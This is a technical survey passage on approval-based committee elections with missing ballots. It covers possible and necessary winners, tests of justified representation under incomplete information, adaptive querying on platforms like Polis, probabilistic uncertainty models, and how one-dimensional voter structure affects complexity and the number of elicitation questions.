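A committee W is necessary exactly when no rival beats it in any completion. To check this, one can take each rival in turn and fill in the unknown approvals as favourably as possible for that rival. The rival's lead over W is a sum over voters, so one can fill in each voter's unknown approvals separately. Only the candidates in W or the rival committee matter, and there are at most 2*k* of them, so there are at most 4<sup>k</sup> cases per voter.

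To show that a committee is possible, we need a single completion in which no rival beats it. In the PAV example, approving b helps {a, b} against one rival but hurts it against another. This conflict doesn't arise when testing whether a committee is necessary, because we can use a different completion for each rival.

Suppose two more voters in that example approve {a, c}. The committee {a, c} now scores 9.5 whatever the undecided voters approve, while {a, b} can score at most 9 and {b, c} at most 9.5. So {a, c} is a necessary committee, and the organiser can announce it without asking anyone else.

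Under AV with free gaps, the test is even simpler and works for any committee size. W is necessary if each member has at least as many known approvals as any outsider has known and unknown approvals combined.

### The chances of a single candidate

In a job search, an applicant may care only about their own chances. Imber and colleagues call a candidate a possible member if they belong to a winning committee under some way of filling in the unknown approvals, and a necessary member if they do so under every way. An employer could send an early rejection to anyone who is no longer a possible member.

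If possible committees are easy to recognise, so are possible members, since one can try every set of *k* − 1 colleagues. This applies to AV with free gaps and CC with ranked gaps. Possible members are also easy to recognise for AV with ranked gaps, although recognising possible committees is NP-complete there. In the example with five voters, a is a possible member. If v1, v2 and v3 all approve a, then a has three approvals and only c has as many. Each voter who approves a adds at most one approval to any rival, so a never falls behind. Approvals of a can only endanger b's seat, which doesn't matter for this question.

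A necessary member need not belong to any necessary committee. Suppose all three voters approve a, v1 also approves b, v2 also approves c, and v3 has not judged b or c. With two seats, a always wins one under AV, but v3's answer can give the other to b or c, so no committee is necessary. For fixed *k*, Imber and colleagues show how to recognise necessary members in polynomial time under AV with free or ranked gaps, and under CC with ranked gaps. They leave other cases open.

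### Fair representation despite gaps

An organiser may accept a fair committee even if it isn't the winner under a particular rule. Justified representation (JR) requires that in every group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all approve some common candidate, at least one voter approves a committee member. Some committee always satisfies JR. It is weaker than the semi-strong version discussed earlier, which requires every voter in the group to approve a committee member.

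Imber and colleagues prove that one can check in polynomial time whether a committee possibly or necessarily satisfies JR, for all three kinds of gaps and without fixing the committee size. Each question requires checking only one completion. A voter who approves a committee member can never belong to a neglected group, whomever else they approve. In the completion most favorable to JR, every voter whose approval of some committee member is unknown approves all their unknown candidates, and every other voter rejects theirs. In the least favorable completion, voters reject their unknown committee members and approve as many of their other unknown candidates as the known rankings allow.

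For example, suppose four voters are filling two seats, and the committee is {a, b}. Voter v1 approves only a, and v2 approves only b. Voter v3 approves c, rejects b and has not judged a. Voter v4 rejects a and b and has not judged c. Here, JR requires that whenever two voters approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a committee member. If v3 rejects a and v4 approves c, both approve c but neither approves a committee member, so JR fails. If v3 approves a or v4 rejects c, JR holds. The committee therefore possibly satisfies JR, but not necessarily.

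Two stronger requirements concern ℓ-cohesive groups, which are groups of voters large enough to claim ℓ seats who all approve the same ℓ candidates. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one voter in the group approves ℓ committee members, and proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that the group's voters between them approve ℓ committee members. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a committee meets either requirement, even on complete ballots. Imber and colleagues show that this check takes polynomial time on complete ballots if the committee size is fixed, and ask whether the same is true when some approvals are unknown.

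One can quickly tell whether a committee satisfies EJR or PJR in every completion. EJR fails if at least ℓ·*n*/*k* voters approve the same ℓ candidates and each approves fewer than ℓ committee members. For each set of ℓ candidates, one can count the voters who could still cast such a ballot. Each voter's unknown approvals can be filled in independently of the others', so EJR fails in some completion exactly when this count reaches ℓ·*n*/*k* for some set. For PJR, one also tries every set of fewer than ℓ committee members that the group might approve between them. It remains open whether one can quickly tell if at least one completion satisfies EJR or PJR.

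### Asking each voter about a few candidates

Sometimes nearly all answers are missing. On Polis, an online platform for public debate, participants write comments and agree or disagree with the comments of others. In a debate about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments but voted on only about 11 each, on average. Choosing a few comments to represent the debate amounts to electing a committee, as Halpern, Kehne and colleagues point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022). With so many votes missing, hardly any committee is certain to win whatever the missing votes are. They study instead how many questions are enough to find a fair committee.

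In Halpern and colleagues' model, each query shows a random voter at most *t* of the *m* candidates. If the organiser must fix all queries in advance, guaranteeing justified representation (JR) can require a very large number of them. Suppose there are two seats, half of the voters approve only x, and the other half approve only y and z. JR then requires electing x, but half the voters approve each of the three candidates, so only voters who see at least two of them at once can reveal that x differs from the others. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs, and an organiser who asks about fewer than 275 of them fails with probability at least 1/6, even if all voters answer every question. For a larger committee, Halpern and colleagues found an example that requires on the order of *m*<sup>11</sup> queries.

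An organiser who can react to earlier answers needs far fewer queries. In the example, a first round would show that only x, y and z have any support, and a second round would ask about these three together. The general algorithm shows voters a provisional committee together with a few other candidates, and estimates from their answers how much each of these candidates would add to the PAV score. It replaces the least useful member with the best of these candidates, and repeats this until no addition would raise the average score per voter by 1/*k* or more. The final committee satisfies EJR with high probability after on the order of *m*·*k*<sup>6</sup>·log *k*·log *m* queries.

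The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates, but the constant is huge. For 200 candidates, five seats, 20 questions per voter and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about four billion voters. The results were much better in experiments, where Halpern and colleagues used 13 Polis debates with 87 to 1,000 voters and let each voter judge 20 comments. A refined version of the algorithm, which reuses old answers and shows promising comments more often, met a sufficient condition for EJR in 83% of the runs. AV met this condition in 62% of the runs, although it had access to all votes. But most votes in these debates were missing, so they had software predict them first. Such predictions tend to be more regular than real opinions, which may have made the task easier.

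*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to CC, counting each question about a single candidate as one query. With complete ballots, electing the committee one seat at a time guarantees 63% of the best score. Getting close to that guarantee requires on the order of *m*<sup>2</sup> queries if they are fixed in advance. If each query can depend on earlier answers, about *m* are enough, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of seats. The algorithm queries a new random sample of voters before filling each seat.

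Their theorem assumes only that at least *k* voters approve somebody, which is too weak. If only one voter in a million approves anyone, a small sample will almost certainly miss them. The bound makes sense if the best committee represents a fixed share of the electorate. Lindeboom and colleagues also study voters who sometimes answer wrongly, in which case about *n*·*m* queries are necessary, the number of entries in the matrix.

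Another option is to ask only a random sample of voters for complete ballots. According to *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), on the order of *k*<sup>4</sup>·log *m* ballots, up to factors logarithmic in *k*, are enough to find a committee that satisfies a stronger version of EJR with high probability. This number doesn't depend on the size of the electorate and grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. But each sampled voter has to judge every candidate, which participants on Polis cannot do.

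### Unknown approvals as probabilities

A question mark treats approval and rejection as equally open, but past choices or recommendation software may suggest that one is more likely. Aziz, Kagita and colleagues (2024), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty*, compare four ways to describe such information:

- a voter approves each unknown candidate with probability 1/2,
- each entry of the matrix has its own probability,
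- each voter has a list of possible ballots with probabilities, or
- there is one list of possible profiles for the whole electorate.

In the first two models, all entries are independent. In all four models, one can check in polynomial time whether a given committee is certain to satisfy JR. Deciding whether any such committee exists is NP-complete, even if only two profiles are possible. If every entry is uncertain, any candidate could be the only one all voters approve, so only a committee of all candidates is certain to satisfy JR.

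The probability that a committee satisfies JR would be more useful to know, but computing it is #P-complete even in the first model, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Suppose there are two seats and four voters, x, y, z and u. Both x and y approve one outsider, and both y and z approve another. Each voter approves the committee member p with probability 1/2, and nobody approves the second member. JR holds if at least one of x and y and at least one of y and z approve p. This happens when y approves p or when x and z both do, so the probability is 5/8. On larger networks of voters, the same calculation counts the sets of points that touch every link, a well-known #P-complete problem. In the first model, the calculation is easy when only outsiders have unknown approvals, because each outsider can be treated separately and the results multiplied.

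*Social Welfare Maximization in Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (Aziz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies how to compute the probability that a given committee wins under AV. If each voter approves each candidate independently with a given probability, this takes polynomial time, because the candidates' numbers of approvals are also independent. The algorithm adds up, over all *t*, the probability that the least-approved member has exactly *t* approvals and no outsider has more. If each voter instead has a list of possible ballots, the problem is NP-hard even for a single seat.

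The committee with the most expected approvals is not always the likeliest winner. The following matrix gives each voter's probability of approving each candidate:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

With two seats, {a, c}, {b, c} and {c, d} each have 3.5 expected approvals (the paper gives 2.5, which appears to be a slip), but {a, c} wins with probability 19/32 and the other two with probability 18/32 each. For a fixed number of seats, trying every committee finds the most likely winner. When entries are independent, it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for an arbitrary number of seats.

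If each unknown approval has probability 1/2, the committee with the most expected approvals has at least a 1/2 chance of getting at least half as many approvals as the best committee. This is because no committee can get more than twice the chosen committee's expected number of approvals, and the chosen committee reaches that expected number at least half the time. With other probabilities, the guarantee can fail. For example, if a single voter approves each of 1,000 candidates with probability 1%, the voter almost certainly approves somebody, but any candidate chosen in advance has only a 1% chance of being approved.

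## Does knowing that voters lie on a line make up for missing answers?

An organiser who lacks a voter's answers may still know roughly where the voter stands. If the organiser also knows the candidates' positions, they can rule out many ballots. This can greatly reduce the number of questions to ask, and it makes some problems easier when voters rank the candidates. With approval ballots, however, working out who can still win can be harder than if the organiser knew nothing about the voters' positions.

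### Voters with a range of positions

In *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, every candidate has a known position, and each voter's position lies somewhere in a known interval. With several issues, there is one interval per issue. For approval voting, the organiser also knows each voter's approval radius. A completion fixes one position for each voter. On a line, this is the dichotomous Euclidean model with uncertain voter positions.

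Suppose villagers vote on five sites for a clinic. Sites a, b, c and d are at kilometres 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a road, and e is at kilometre 10.

| Villager | Lives at kilometre | Will travel | Possible ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 10 | 0.5 km | {e} |
| v2 | 2 | 0.5 km | {b} |
| v3 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1 km | {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {b, c}, {b, c, d}, {c, d} |
| v4 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 km | {c}, {c, d}, {d} |

If v3's missing answers can be filled in freely, v3 could have any of 32 ballots. On a line, a voter with a given approval radius has at most 2*m* + 1 possible ballots, because moving the voter changes the ballot only where a candidate enters or leaves that radius.

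Site e has one approval and can win only if no other site gets two. Since v2 approves b, v3 cannot approve b and therefore approves c and d. v4 also approves at least one of these, so e cannot win. If the organiser knew nothing about v3 and v4, both might approve only e.

### Why possible winners become hard to recognise

If missing answers could be filled in freely, every undecided voter could approve the candidate in question and nobody else. When voters lie on a line, this may not be possible. A voter who approves the candidate may also have to approve neighbouring candidates, and a voter who cannot approve the candidate may still have to approve somebody else.

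*Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* proves that recognising possible winners under approval voting is NP-complete even in one dimension. The proof starts from the problem of fitting jobs on a single machine, where each job has a length, an arrival time and a deadline. Each time slot becomes a candidate on the line. Each job becomes a voter whose radius is half the job's length, and whose possible positions keep the approved stretch between arrival and deadline. One more candidate, far away, has a single certain supporter. This candidate can win exactly when no two voters approve the same time slot, which means that no two jobs overlap. In the example, v3 is a job of length two, and v2 and v4 are jobs of length one. (The printed range of positions extends slightly too far to the right and lets a voter approve the slot after the deadline. Ending the range just before that point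 repairs the proof.)

The proof needs voters with different radii. If all voters share one radius, or if the radius belongs to the candidate as in VI, possible winners on a line are easy to recognise, though the paper does not treat this case. We can assume that every voter who can approve candidate e does so, because that gives e one approval and any rival at most one. If we restrict these voters to the positions from which they approve e, then e's total is fixed at some number *M*.

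Let F(*t*) be the number of voters who stand at or to the left of *t*. Each candidate's approvers are all the voters in a fixed stretch of the line, so e wins if F rises by at most *M* over each rival's stretch. The voters' ranges also require F to rise over any stretch by at least the number of voters whose whole range lies inside it. By Hall's marriage theorem, these conditions are enough to assign every voter a position. Because the conditions only limit differences between values of F, a shortest-path algorithm can find whole numbers that satisfy them or show that none exist. When the voters' radii differ, a candidate's approvers may no longer be all the voters in a stretch, because a voter with a small radius can stand among them without approving the candidate.

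Even with different radii, the problem is manageable when there are few candidates. In *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025) group voters by the set of ballots they could cast, then use an integer program to decide how many voters in each group cast each ballot. This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates for any fixed number of dimensions, although the running time may grow extremely fast with the number of candidates.

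### Winners who are already certain

Necessary winners are again easier to recognise, because one can test each rival separately, using the ballots that help that rival most. In the example, b is not a necessary winner, because c gets two approvals if v3 approves {c, d} and v4 approves c. But if the organiser learns that v3 lives at or before kilometre 2.5, b is certain to get two approvals and no other site can get more, so b is a necessary winner.

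The published algorithm lists all of a voter's possible ballots. In the plane, it draws a circle with the voter's radius around each candidate, and the circles cut the voter's rectangle into regions, each with its own ballot. The algorithm then sweeps a vertical line across the plane and finds the regions at the points where circles cross or begin. The method covers one and two dimensions. The paper leaves out higher dimensions because it is unclear where the sweep should stop.

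For a single seat, however, listing whole ballots is unnecessary. Comparing a candidate with one rival requires knowing only which of the two a voter can approve, and that depends on two spheres and a box. A computer can check this in polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions.

Necessary committees of a fixed size *k* can be checked the same way for all Thiele rules, with at most 2*k* spheres. Possible committees are at least as hard to identify as possible winners, because one can add *k* − 1 candidates who are certain of a seat, and the last seat then goes to whoever would win the original election. This holds for AV, PAV and CC. So if voters can have different radii, the problem is no longer easy for AV with free gaps or for CC with ranked gaps.

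### Rankings, where one dimension helps

Under a positional scoring rule, each voter gives a candidate points according to where the voter ranks that candidate. Plurality gives one point to the voter's favourite, and veto gives one point to everyone but the last. Under *k*-approval, the top *k* candidates get one point each, so every voter approves the same number of candidates. If the organiser knows only some of each voter's comparisons, recognising possible winners is NP-complete for essentially all of these rules except plurality and veto.

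When voters lie on a line, whether a candidate e can win under *k*-approval can be decided in polynomial time. A voter's *k* nearest candidates are next to each other on the line, so each voter again becomes a job that occupies consecutive time slots, but now all jobs have length *k*. One first has every voter who can approve e do so, then sets the number of machines to e's number of approvals. Candidate e can win exactly when all jobs fit, and a known polynomial-time algorithm checks this for jobs of equal length.

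In the plane, the problem is NP-complete again for *k* ≥ 3. The proof places candidate e far above a line of other candidates. Voters near the line approve *k* neighbouring candidates on it, while voters near e approve e and *k* − 1 neighbouring candidates on the line. This produces jobs of two lengths, which is enough to make the scheduling problem hard.

| Rule | Possible winners on a line | Possible winners in the plane | Necessary winners |
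|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| *k*-approval, fixed *k* ≥ 3 | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Approval voting, each voter with their own radius | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |

Shachnai and colleagues extended the result for the line to every rule that gives points to a fixed number *k* of top candidates, even if those candidates get different numbers of points. Their jobs use a number of machines that changes over time. The running time is on the order of *n*<sup>1+k+3k²</sup>·*m*<sup>3</sup>, which is polynomial for fixed *k* but far from practical. The Eurovision Song Contest gives points to ten songs, so the exponent of *n* would be 311. The problem remains open for Borda, which gives *m* − 1 points to the favourite, *m* − 2 to the next and so on.

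The problem is harder when votes have different weights, even if the voters lie on a line. Suppose shareholders who hold 2*A* shares in total will each vote for x or y, and shareholders with another *A* shares will vote for z. Under plurality, z can win only if the first group's shares split equally between x and y, and deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete Partition problem. For weighted voters on a line, the problem under *k*-approval can be solved in polynomial time if every voter approves at least half the candidates, and is NP-complete otherwise.

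### Single-peaked rankings with gaps

An organiser may know the order of the candidates but not their exact positions. Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, assumed that voters' rankings are single-peaked in a known order, and asked which candidates can still beat every rival head to head. With an odd number of voters, the candidate who beats every rival is always the median of the voters' favourites, so it is enough to find the leftmost and rightmost favourite that each voter's known comparisons allow.

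For example, suppose five voters' favourites lie in the ranges 1–2, 2–4, 3–3, 3–5 and 5–7. The leftmost possible favourites are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5, with median 3, and the rightmost are 2, 4, 3, 5 and 7, with median 4. Only options 3 and 4 can therefore win. If the second voter rules out option 4 as a favourite, both medians are 3, so option 3 is certain to win.

With dichotomous preferences, the most-approved candidate is also the one no rival beats head-to-head, yet recognising a possible winner can be NP-complete even when voters lie on a line. Walsh's answer depends on a single-peaked ranking only through the voter's favourite, whereas an approval ballot covers a stretch of the line whose length matters. The advantage of rankings also depends on the voting rule. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Walsh proved that, with weighted voters,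 recognising its possible winners is NP-complete even for three candidates with single-peaked rankings.

If the organiser does not know whether the rankings are single-peaked, a known order again makes the check easy. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* shows that it is enough to look for two patterns in each voter's known comparisons:

- The voter prefers both x and z to some y between them.
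- The voter prefers a to b and d to c, where b and c both lie between a and d.

The second pattern rules out a single-peaked ranking because whichever of b and c the voter likes less has a better candidate on each side. If neither pattern occurs, one can complete that voter's ranking without considering other voters' rankings.

If the order of the candidates on the line is not given, the problem stays NP-complete even when one voter gives a complete ranking. That ranking determines the order of the candidates on each side of the voter's favourite, but not which side each candidate is on. Choosing the sides is as hard as dividing a set into two parts so that neither part contains all three members of any given triple.

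For single-crossing rankings, knowing the order of the voters seems to help less. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexity of Recognizing Incomplete Single-Crossing Preferences*, proved that completing partial rankings to single-crossing ones is NP-complete when the order of the voters is unknown. For a given order, they found a polynomial-time algorithm if every voter ranks some favourites and leaves the rest unranked, but could not settle the general case. An example from the paper has four voters in a fixed order:

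| Voter | Known comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | a over b, b over c |
| 2 | c over b |
| 3 | b over a |
| 4 | a over c |

The order of voters fits the known answers for each pair of candidates separately. But the preference switches from a to b between voters 1 and 3, so voter 4 must prefer b to a. It also switches from b to c between voters 1 and 2, so voter 4 must prefer c to b, and hence c to a, which contradicts the known answer. With approvals and a known order of voters, each candidate can be checked separately, so no such chain can arise.

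### How many questions recover a ballot?

If the organiser can still question voters, knowing the order of the candidates can save many questions. Suppose each question asks whether the voter approves of one particular candidate. The counts below are a direct calculation, not a published result.

Under CEI a ballot contains either the first *j* candidates or the last *j* candidates, which gives 2*m* possible ballots when the empty and the full ballot are counted once. Suppose a voter is first asked about the first candidate on the line. If the answer is yes, the ballot contains the first *j* candidates for some *j* from 1 to *m*. If it is no, the ballot is empty or one of the *m* − 1 stretches that end at the last candidate and leave out the first. Either way, *m* possibilities remain, and each further question can halve them. This takes 1 + log<sub>2</sub> *m* questions in total, rounded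 up, or 8 for 100 candidates. No method can always do better, since no yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the possible ballots.

Under CI there are *m*(*m* + 1)/2 + 1 possible ballots, or 5,051 for 100 candidates. Thirteen yes-or-no answers could in principle tell these 5,051 ballots apart, but thirteen questions about single candidates may not. A voter who approves nobody answers no every time, and until the last question the ballot might still contain the one remaining candidate. The worst case is therefore all *m* questions, the same as without the CI restriction. If the voter is known to approve at least one candidate, the worst case is still *m* − 1 questions.

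Once the organiser knows one approved candidate, they can find each end of the ballot by binary search, because the left end is at or before that candidate and the right end is at or after it. With 100 candidates, this takes at most 13 more questions. The first approval is easier to find when voters approve more candidates. If every voter approves at least ten of the 100, asking about every tenth candidate finds an approved one, and the organiser can work out the whole ballot in at most 17 questions.

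Comparisons can also help find a first approved candidate. If a voter says they don't approve x, we don't learn which side of x their approved candidates are on. But if the voter also has a single-peaked ranking in the same order, with the approved candidates on top, asking which of two neighbours they prefer shows which side their favourite is on. Seven such questions find the favourite among 100 candidates. One more shows whether the voter approves that favourite, and therefore whether they approve anyone. In total, at most 21 questions recover any CI ballot.

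Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, counted the comparisons needed to learn a voter's full ranking of *m* candidates. In general it takes on the order of *m*·log *m* comparisons, but if rankings are single-peaked in a known order, it takes on the order of *m*. That number can't be much lower, because 2<sup>m−1</sup> rankings are single-peaked in any given order. If voters rank candidates by distance and the organiser knows the candidates' numerical positions, it takes only on the order of log *m*.

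| What the organiser wants to learn about a voter | Questions for 100 candidates, worst case |
|---|---|
| any approval ballot | 100 |
| CI ballot, no approved candidate known | 100 |
| CI ballot, one approved candidate known | 13 |
| CEI ballot | 8 |
| any ranking | at least 525 |
| single-peaked ranking, order known | at least 99 |
| ranking by distance, positions known | 13 |

When voters lie on a line, learning a voter's approval ballot takes far fewer questions than learning a single-peaked ranking, provided that the organiser can find one candidate the voter approves of. Conitzer showed that if the order of the candidates is unknown, another voter's complete ranking can replace it. A single approval ballot cannot, because it shows only that its approved candidates are next to each other on the line.

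The same calculation works with the roles of voters and candidates swapped. If the organiser knows a VEI order of 1,000 voters, eleven voters' answers about a candidate are enough to determine all of that candidate's approvers. For 20 candidates, that is 220 answers instead of 20,000.

These savings depend on every ballot fitting the line exactly. A voter who approves only the first and last of 100 candidates violates CEI, but the search for a CEI ballot wouldn't detect this. After approving the first candidate, the voter would say no to each later candidate they were asked about, unless one happened to be the last, and the search would record a ballot with only the first candidate. An extra question about a randomly chosen candidate would sometimes expose such errors, but it would use up some of the savings.
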